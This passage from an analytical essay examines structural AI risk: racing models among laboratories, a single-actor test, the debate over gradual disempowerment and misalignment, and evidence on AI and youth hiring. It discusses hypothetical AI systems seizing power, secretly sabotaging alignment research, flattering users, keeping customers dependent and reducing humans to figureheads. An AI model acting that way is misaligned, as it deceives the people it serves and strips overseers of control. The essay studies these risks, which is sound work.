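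Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's example. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits itself to caution. Convincing them is the hard part. The researchers' model can also explain why firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

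### One laboratory against a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to running the single-actor test in full. In the model, three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The model starts with each laboratory devoting half its computing power to this, and with the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent. Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

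| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One laboratory nearly stops research, and the others respond | 57% |
| Every laboratory spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 53.6% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger that its own research adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| A common rule limits everyone's research | 6% |

When one laboratory nearly stops, its two rivals partly follow, cutting their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. Gan's equations imply that the risk would have been about 61 per cent if they had not reacted, so most of the improvement comes directly from the first laboratory's own cut. Its restraint reduces the risk about a quarter as much as the common rule does. By the single-actor test, this risk is largely but not entirely structural.

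When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory keeps without winning, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that.

The model also shows why the second half of the test refers to incentives. Making every laboratory spend more on safety leaves the reward for speed in place, so the laboratories respond by raising their research to 75 per cent of their computing power, which uses up part of the gain. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

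Different assumptions would change these figures, and the model leaves out some influences on real companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety, and that the effect has to be established for each setting.

### Who counts as one actor

The test's result can depend on how the analyst counts actors. Suppose the 20 companies in the worked example are divided equally between two countries. If one government makes its ten companies perfectly careful, the risk falls to 89.3 per cent. An international body with power over all 20 could remove the risk by itself, so none of the risk would count as structural if the analyst treated that body as the actor.

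Published models differ on this point too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a race between two equal players, but accepts that private companies and smaller states might also take part. The right level depends on who can make the decision. A government can often control its own companies, but nobody controls both the American and Chinese governments. The number of actors also depends on how few people control the leading AI systems, which is disputed.

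In the fatal Uber crash, the test's result depends on whose behaviour is changed and which harm is considered. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough to have prevented the crash if its brake had not been disabled. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. If one engineer had refused to disable the brake, a colleague might have done it instead. If Uber had kept the brake enabled, that crash would probably not have happened. But if other companies were under the same pressure, Uber's decision would have done much less to prevent a similar crash somewhere in the industry. The crash was therefore not very structural at the level of the company, although the wider risk of such crashes may have been.

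Some actors can also change the rules for everyone else. When a legislature passes a liability law, only one actor has changed its behaviour, but the law changes the incentives of every company in the country. If this counted as reforming one actor, almost no risk within a country would be structural. It makes more sense to count it as a change in incentives, and to apply the single-actor half of the test only to people and organisations that work under the rules.

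A large company can fall between the two, because it may be able to persuade its rivals to adopt a new standard. The analyst can then estimate separately how much the company's own caution would reduce the risk and how much of the reduction would come from others following it.

### What the test misses

A risk can pass the first half of the test just because many people could cause it. If 20 unconnected people each wanted to release a dangerous virus, stopping one would hardly change the risk, but the cause would be malice. The second half of the test is meant to exclude such cases, since better incentives may do little to deter people who want to cause a disaster. Restricting access to the virus might work, but that would be a remedy for misuse.

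The opposite mistake occurs when one company's product reshapes society. Suppose nearly everyone gets news and advice from one company's AI system. The system works as intended and nobody misuses it, but newspapers close and people lose other ways to check what they are told. The company could greatly reduce the harm by redesigning its product, so the risk doesn't count as structural under the single-actor test. Yet it arises from AI's effect on institutions, which was half of the original idea of structural risk.

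One could reply that if this company withdrew from a market that favours a single large supplier, another might take its place and have the same reasons to keep people dependent. The risk would then pass the test, at least over a period long enough for a replacement to grow. But if no other company could take over for many years, the outcome depends on one company's choices, and a regulator could deal with that company directly. The test is therefore better at identifying pressures that many actors share than at identifying every harm that works through institutions. Even when a risk passes, the test doesn't settle whether any of those actors deserves less blame.

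Removing competition would not necessarily remove the danger either. A lone developer in Polborn's model chooses a safer level than competitors do, but in *Racing to Ruin* even a monopolist keeps developing the technology as long as the extra profit outweighs the added risk of disaster.

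## Whether structural risk is separate from misalignment and concentrated power

A risk can pass the single-actor test without being new. Competition may push every laboratory to deploy AI systems it doesn't understand, but if one of those systems then seizes power, that is an outcome misalignment researchers already worry about. A critic can therefore accept that incentives matter and still deny that they create a separate danger.

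Tom Davidson makes this case against gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that he calls "very rough" and wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that if the AI systems are misaligned, the danger is misalignment, which competition makes worse. If they are aligned, they serve somebody, and those people keep their power even if everyone else loses theirs, so the danger is power concentration, in which a small group controls most economic, political or military power.

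Davidson accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose their power, but he guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation, and it is unclear from his wording whether he is comparing the scenarios with each of those dangers separately or with both combined.

### What "aligned" means

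Kulveit replied under the post that the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. Under one possible definition, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, and without leaving a few people in charge. Under another, an aligned system does what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit agrees with Davidson if alignment is defined that way.

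For example, a company might want its AI system to sell as many subscriptions as possible, and the system might do so by making lonely customers dependent on it. The system is aligned with the company but not with the customers. If "misaligned" covers every system whose use leaves humanity worse off, then every AI catastrophe involves misalignment by definition, and we learn nothing about causes from the first half of the dilemma.

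Davidson found the clarification useful but still disagreed. If AI systems met Kulveit's weaker standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does overall about power-seeking AI.

### Wages, property and taxes

Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that wages would disappear if machines replaced human labour, but argues that if the machines earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners could have AI systems invest it for them.

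If AI systems earned wages, people could quickly build more computers and run more systems, until competition pushed those wages down to roughly the cost of running one. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax more than half and give it to people. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners, since an investor can let an AI system trade without supervision and still keep the profits. He expects great inequality, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he expects humans as a group to remain rich.

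Kulveit answered that property and taxation both depend on the state. Shares are worth little if courts stop enforcing the owner's rights. People may also have no say over money collected in their name. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which he traces to thirteenth-century customs collectors. The king once had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but now has almost no influence over either.

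Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on it completely. Someone answering for Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer, because wages limit the harm a bad government can do by taking people's assets, and people without wages would lose that protection.

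AI systems wouldn't necessarily end up with the assets. If a government confiscates everyone's shares, the people who run the government gain power, unless they have lost control of it too. The same weakness applies to another reply, that most Americans and Canadians could miss out on the growth because they had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant observed that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they mainly favour the humans who are allowed to invest.

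A better objection is that AI-run organisations might blur the line between business costs and consumption, as companies already can. For instance, one might buy chips for its own purposes and record them as an investment. The economy could then increasingly serve AI systems even if humans owned everything on paper, and a tax on profits would miss this spending. Davidson called this idea distinctive and interesting. However, an organisation that did this against its owners' wishes would be misaligned with them, so the case falls under the first half of his dilemma.

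Davidson suggested that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the proceeds to invest, and let people spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new decision to redistribute money each year. They would still depend on the state to respect their property, so this would solve only part of the problem Kulveit raised.

### Who shapes culture

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce most of what people read, watch and listen to. Davidson replies that people with money would still decide what sells. He expects that some would fall for addictive or manipulative products, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He does not consider this argument conclusive.

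Kulveit objected that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. A producer with overwhelming influence over culture can change what its customers want. He claimed that anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how wealth might fail to protect someone from other people's ideas.

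Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. The person answering for Kulveit replied that humans already produce clickbait for money. The shareholders of a clickbait company may dislike what it does to readers, and may even read the clickbait themselves, but the company still has to compete for attention.

Davidson's strongest argument is that harmful ideas tend to weaken the people who hold them. If an idea left Musk addicted to his phone, he would lose influence and others would be less likely to copy him. But this argument applies only to ideas that quickly harm the people who hold them. An executive who believes in handing every decision to AI may gain an advantage for years, while the loss of human control comes later and affects everyone.

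### Whether leaders would give up control

Davidson accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose power too. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading companies and the US and Chinese governments. Aligned AI could give them honest warnings if they were about to lose control. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each could reward the others' restraint and punish cheating. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while AI systems competed on their behalf, and later take over whatever their own systems had won.

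Kulveit rejects this picture of how states and large companies work. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they direct it. A government's AI systems would probably serve the government as an institution, and officials would approve whatever the systems had already decided. If the systems instead served the president personally, the United States would have changed from a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist that change.

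An AI system might faithfully serve a hospital's revenue targets even though the patients and the managers would all prefer cheaper care. The dilemma doesn't cover cases like this because it depends on the assumption that aligned AI serves particular people.

Davidson asked what would make a government's AI systems loyal to the state rather than to its leaders, and why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. If the systems did serve the state's official purposes, one of those purposes would be protecting its people. The person who answered for Kulveit on property and culture did not address these questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power needs to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The same requirement applies to Davidson's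 preferred outcome, since a small group's rule isn't automatically permanent.

Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on what people are supposed to have lost. In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim complained that disempowerment implies losing control that we have now, but that writers leave this control poorly defined. A person who hires an accountant gives up many decisions but little power, as long as she can dismiss him. Handing decisions to AI seems much more dangerous if people cannot later take them back.

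### Krueger's replies

Krueger objected that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, although the paper argues that losses in one part of society cause losses in others. He worried most that people would come to believe they should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. That belief could spread even while people still had money, and lead them to give up their economic and political influence.

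Davidson replied that the same connections could protect people, because they start with money, cultural influence and control of the state, and each can help preserve the others. Neither side offered evidence about whether the feedback would protect people or weaken their position. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could spread a culture favourable to handing control to AI, even without prior economic loss. But he thought "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" described the danger better than an interplay between economy, culture and state.

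Krueger suggested that some leaders would knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward. Leaders who refused would fall behind, so even those who cared about the distant future might have to accept. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, because a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed, arguing that people can face real trade-offs and choose short-term gains, and might even deliberately build power-seeking AI when they know how to avoid it. His main objection was that safe AI systems might perform far worse than unsafe ones, so researchers could find a solution to alignment that competitors would refuse to use.

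This is one of the best arguments for studying structure separately. Misaligned AI would be the immediate cause of harm, as Davidson says, but alignment researchers would have finished their technical work without preventing the harm. Someone would also have to make the safe systems cheaper, or stop competitors from gaining by using unsafe ones.

Krueger also challenged Davidson's standard, which was whether gradual disempowerment was about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. Krueger thought it only had to be "plausible enough to be worth considering", and Davidson qualified the claim in his post. If extreme power concentration had a 10 per cent chance, for instance, a risk ten times less likely would still have a 1 per cent chance. That is high for a permanent loss of human control, though reducing that risk might not be the best use of the next million dollars.

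By the end of the exchange, they agreed that competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI. They still disagreed about how likely this was to disempower everyone if the AI did not seek power, and about whether it was a separate danger.

### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the theory. In his first scenario, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. About 20 leading companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their systems for particular customers. The systems are so useful that anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, but they spend a growing share of resources, eventually more than 99 per cent, on purposes that people do not value.

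In this scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that the next 20 years are all that matter, others that AI should succeed humanity. Customers prefer systems that reassure them, so companies stop investing in honest ones. Countries cannot agree to stop, because verifying a promise would require one country's AI to inspect the other's training data and code, and neither will allow it. Humanity loses almost all its influence over the future, even if nobody dies.

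Davidson thought this was coherent but unlikely on such a scale. Culture often changes radically as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. He also expects power to be more concentrated, which would make agreement easier. A commenter replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, and that spending more time with a growing number of AI systems could change a culture much as mass immigration can.

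He also doubted that AI would stay only moderately misaligned. If the systems were reasonably helpful, millions of them could work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human, and they might solve the problem. If they secretly sabotaged that work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. But he acknowledged that moderate misalignment might persist, for example if alignment became harder as the systems became more capable.

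In his second scenario, researchers have solved alignment. Companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer AI that flatters them and governments prefer AI that defends their policies. The companies then convince themselves that their products are honest, so even their own staff never hear the warnings. A minority of people use truthful AI, but they own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

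Davidson found this risk more convincing than he had expected, but still did not think it was large. AI has to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Company employees would also have strong reasons to want accurate advice. Another participant was less confident that leaders would use good advice, since many already appoint bad advisers.

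If this scenario is possible, it is an exception to the dilemma, because everyone loses power even though people know how to align AI. One could call the flattering systems misaligned because they don't give users what the users would want on reflection, but this only brings back the dispute about definitions.

### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to resist, and someone powerful will be trying to make it succeed. A gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and they could use AI to help. They would also all have a reason to act if everyone stood to lose everything.

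This argument is sensible as long as people can still act when they understand the problem, but the theory predicts that they lose leverage over time. For example, a government might find it fairly easy to change a tax rate ten years from now, but very hard to take property from AI-run companies that had spent those years lobbying it. Davidson himself would want humans to keep ultimate ownership of such companies until there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. That is a precaution to take early, and it suggests asking how hard each decision would be to reverse.

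### How kings lost their power

Kulveit compared future leaders to the British monarch, in whose name the state does many things he does not decide. Presidents and shareholders could perhaps also keep their titles while losing their power, as kings did.

A commenter under the post objected that the British monarchy's loss of power was hardly gradual or peaceful. Charles I defied Parliament, and rebels beheaded him. The monarchy returned with more restrictions, but James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much tighter limits. After revolutions in America and in France, where Louis XVI was beheaded, British kings gave up most of their remaining powers without a fight. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and others then surrendering, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

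The history supports only part of Kulveit's comparison. Formal authority can outlast real power. But kings lost much of their real power to people who wanted it and were willing to fight, so the history is poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone seizing it. The power also passed to other humans, so the history is not a precedent for all humans losing it.

The same history also counts against Davidson's confidence in leaders. Charles and James had every reason to protect their positions and still failed, because a leader who knows he is losing power can do little about it if others have become strong enough to take it.

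The commenter also described a more peaceful mechanism, though he thought it mattered less. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too. Some aristocrats read their work and sincerely came to support limits on royal power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire. If AI systems became the most engaging writers, they might similarly persuade people to give power to AI.

But Voltaire had few equally witty opponents. With AI, even a small budget might be enough to produce content that is about as engaging as possible. The commenter thought that groups on the side of humans might therefore compete on equal terms even if they funded only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content. He also hoped that being right was part of why Voltaire succeeded. Being right would help only if readers saw both sides, and whoever controlled the distribution of news might prevent that.

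Another participant's account was closer to the theory of gradual disempowerment. Medieval kings depended on powerful nobles, who accepted a king partly because he could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. As kings gained real power of their own, this justification disappeared. In this account, a ruler keeps his position only while he is useful to others, much as ordinary people do in the theory. The comparison works better for dependence than for gradualness, because the end was often violent.

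### A separate danger or a common cause

High blood pressure contributes to strokes, heart attacks and kidney disease. Doctors have good reasons to name, measure and treat it. But a statistician who added deaths from high blood pressure to deaths from strokes and heart attacks would count many people twice.

Competition between AI developers could be a common cause of this kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that misaligned AI takes over in 10 of 100 possible futures and a small group takes control in 10 others, and that competition is necessary for 6 of the AI takeovers and 5 of the cases of power concentration. Removing the competition would prevent 11 of the 20 catastrophes, so competition would deserve a great deal of attention. But someone who listed these 11 as a further "structural risk" would count 31 catastrophes instead of 20.

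The loss of human labour's value could be another common cause. A commenter under Davidson's post suggested that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and thought this was because the governments needed them. If they are right, ending that need would make misaligned AI more dangerous and a small group's rule easier to maintain. Keeping institutions dependent on people could then reduce both dangers, but neither alignment research nor laws against coups would do that.

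Davidson's dilemma also compares a cause, misalignment, with an outcome, power concentration. A small group might gain total power by plotting a coup, or by keeping its wealth while competition impoverishes everyone else. Davidson recognises that these routes are importantly different. Laws against coups would do little to prevent the second, while redistributing income might do a lot. A list of mechanisms therefore needs a separate entry for each route, even though a list of outcomes needs only one for both.

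The reverse mistake is to infer a structural cause from the outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could, without any competition, leave people with formal authority but no effective influence, because this was the rational way to pursue its goal. The paper compares the result to Tocqueville's picture of a mild, protective power that keeps its subjects in permanent childhood. Evidence that people had become figureheads would therefore not be enough to show that competition or job loss was responsible.

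Calling structure a common cause is therefore a good reply to someone who says it does not deserve study, if the cause contributes substantially to several dangers and acting on it would achieve something that existing work on each danger would not. But anyone who first claimed that structural risk is an additional danger with its own probability gives up that claim by replying this way. Kulveit and colleagues make this stronger claim, because they think humanity as a whole could lose power even if each AI system did what its designers intended. To defend it, they need cases such as institutions that serve none of their members, or people who reject honest AI in favour of flattery. If Davidson's guess is right, such cases would add one or two futures to the 20 catastrophes in the example.

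The dilemma doesn't apply to some other structural risks. For example, AI-assisted surveillance could set off a nuclear war without either misaligned AI or a small group in control of everyone else.

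## Telling AI's effects apart from ordinary social change

Someone can accept that structural risks differ from misalignment and concentrated power, and still see nothing remarkable in them. Cars put stable hands out of work, made oil companies powerful and changed where people lived. If AI has effects of the same kind, a critic may see no reason to call them a special risk. The argument goes like this:

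- Every major technology changes jobs, power and social norms.
- Structural risk from AI consists of such changes.
- Therefore the category covers all technological change, and gives us no reason to object to any of it in particular.

This is the absorption objection. Its first premise is true. Its second omits that structural risk is a risk of *harm*, but adding that condition does not help much, because nearly every large change harms somebody. If the stable hands' lost wages are enough to make the car a structural risk, the critic is right.

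A better answer separates three questions. Did AI cause the change, or would it have happened anyway? Is the change harmful after counting the people who gain from it? And does it weaken society's means of correcting it, such as elections, courts, strikes and a free press? The answers can differ. If machine translation puts translators out of work, AI clearly caused the loss, but cheaper translation may do more good than harm, and a government can still help the translators. If police use AI to identify everyone who attends a protest, hardly anyone loses a job, but people find it harder to object to what the government does.

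### Explanations that cover too much

Krueger's list of ten ways to think about gradual disempowerment partly supports the critic, since he concedes that advertising and political money may already be driving the process. He also mentions customer-service scripts and standard operating procedures, which make work cheap and predictable by taking decisions away from the people who do it, and which a company can introduce with a printed manual. Krueger was worrying about such things before he learned about deep learning in 2012.

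He is not certain that better AI would make this worse. A more capable system could use finer judgement than a crude sales target allows, but that would also tempt people to put it in charge of more.

If a process began decades ago, the fact that it continues today is no evidence that AI is driving it. Someone who blames AI has to show that the process is moving faster or going further than it would without AI.

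Blaming capitalism or the "meta-crisis", the supposed common cause of all modern crises, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Krueger describes the basic problem as poor collective methods of making decisions and making sense of the world. A commenter under his list had often asked supporters of the idea what the roots of the meta-crisis were, and kept hearing about bad decisions and a lack of collective action. The commenter replied that such failings are as old as the fall of civilisations, and also thought that people blame capitalism for so many social ills that the valid criticisms get lost. The commenter later withdrew some of the criticism of the meta-crisis, saying that bad experiences with its enthusiasts might have influenced it.

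Both explanations can be true. But a constant cause cannot by itself explain why something changed when it did. Rich countries had market economies in both 2015 and 2025. If young programmers found work easily in 2015 and struggled in 2025, something else must have changed, even if the pursuit of profit explains why companies responded as they did.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will affect society much as earlier technologies did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduces the essay as a challenge to the idea that AI is an existential threat.

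Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misunderstandings of their view. Their thesis is that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI system and its effects on society. Companies have to turn the system into products, users have to learn how to use them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. This view is easy to mistake for the absorption objection, but they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

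"AI as Normal Technology" lists large-scale harms that past technologies give us reason to expect from AI, including massive job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, concentrated power, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. It calls these risks "systemic" loosely, meaning they go beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

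Narayanan and Kapoor accept many of the harms that other writers call structural, and deny only that these harms are new in kind. This weakens the absorption objection, because AI's resemblance to earlier technologies is then a reason to expect trouble. They recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw, and say in the guide that it matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. They point out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted did not happen.

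Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether institutions will keep working as they have. In a passage quoted in oliviahelens's critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they emphasise continuity between past and future, including in how institutions shape AI's effects. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions adapted in people's favour partly because they needed people. If that need disappears, past success is a much weaker guide to the future. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see that far ahead, and accept that they may eventually have to revise their framework. They compare planning for the world after highly advanced AI to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

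The slow institutional change they describe delays the harm that AI can do, but it would also delay a remedy. They mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by failing to modernise have become obvious.

### Choosing a baseline

To find out whether AI caused a change, researchers need a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI development in question. They can't observe this, so they estimate it from the period before the development, from an existing trend, or from a similar group of people whom the development affected less, though all of these can mislead.

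Suppose 100 young people work in offices and 100 work in trades. AI leads the offices to hire fewer people, and ten who would have joined them become electricians instead. The offices now employ 90 young people and the trades 110. Young employment in the offices has fallen by 10 per cent but is 18 per cent lower than in the trades, even though just as many young people have jobs as before. The trades are a poor baseline here because AI also affected them, by causing workers to move into them.

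### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The same issue arises with the best-known evidence about AI and jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, using GPT-4-based ratings of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks.

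Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. There would have been about 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the others, so the shortfall is 21 out of 110, or about 19 per cent.

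Only the 11 per cent is a fall in the number of jobs. The rest comes from growth elsewhere, and some of that growth may come from people who, like the electricians in the example, would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Across all occupations, employment in this age group fell by 1.9 per cent.

Several details fit an explanation based on AI. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people, but no more of them than before left or lost their jobs. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Even so, the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

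One reason is that the starting date makes a large difference. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost that advantage. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| Starting point | Relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 level | About 17 percentage points |
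| Peak in mid-2020 | About 30 percentage points |
| November 2022 | About 18 percentage points |

Measuring from mid-2020 would wrongly attribute to AI 13 points of decline that only reversed the pandemic boom. But exposed jobs had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022, and they kept falling for more than three years afterwards. A return to normal does not explain that later fall, although some other long-term change might.

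Education complicates the comparison because exposed occupations employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the gap of 18 points since November 2022 shrank to 9. If something unrelated to AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger number is better.

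The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, the difference was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference in other sectors. Applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole American economy would still be a mistake.

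European evidence is also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14 per cent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment rose by 1.8 per cent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed.

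Eurofound, a European Union agency, studied all 27 member countries and did not find that AI had hurt young people disproportionately. It used a wider age range, 15 to 29, and classified occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. Young people's hiring rate fell from 17.9 per cent in 2022 to 15.9 per cent in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 also fell, from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent. The decline in both groups looks more like a general slowdown.

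*Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) discusses a study by Bertheau and four colleagues. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Relative to the least exposed occupations, hires in the most exposed fell by about 22 per cent.

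### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs AI can most easily affect are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers may therefore have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. New employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder when colleagues work at home. A company with remote staff may decide it is simpler to hire someone experienced.

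Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately, each predicted a similar fall in the proportion of new hires who were junior. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. As an illustration of the size, they compare financial analysts, who can often work from home, with construction carpenters, who cannot. By 2025, the mix of new hires in financial analysis had shifted from junior to senior by about 5 percentage points relative to carpentry.

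The timing also gives some support to their explanation. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The think tank Employ America notes in *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* that recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than other workers before the pandemic, and again from early 2021. In September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

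Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to their payroll data, and the gap since November 2022 shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller proportion of young people among new hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements. The measures also differed, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at workers' ages while Lambert and Schindler classified the seniority of each position.

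It may be impossible to divide the decline between remote work and AI. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks, which prepared those tasks for AI. If some jobs were lost only because of both together, the same losses could be attributed to either one.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment instead of the number of jobs. It used a monthly government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many people were looking for their first job after university. Their unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four years, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped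 looking or not yet begun.

This is consistent with the 19 per cent gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant is employed, but not in the exposed occupation. Also, if AI had already made it harder to find work in the summers of 2024 and 2025, they would be a poor baseline for a world without AI, and 2026 could look normal by comparison.

On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

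### What a clear effect of AI would leave open

Even if better data showed that AI caused the whole 19 per cent, that would answer only the first of the three questions.

We cannot tell from the number alone whether the change is harmful. Some of the people affected may have found other work they like just as much, and customers may benefit from cheaper services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs. But people learn much of what they know about their work in their first few jobs. Lambert and Schindler warn that a long decline in junior hiring would leave fewer experienced workers later, reduce productivity and do lasting damage to the careers of those who started at a bad time.

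That harm would be just as real if remote work had caused it, and the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* describes a problem with remote work as "much more manageable" than widespread displacement by AI, since employers could reorganise hybrid work around training and mentoring. Lambert and Schindler think governments would have to consider more dramatic policies if AI were the main cause.

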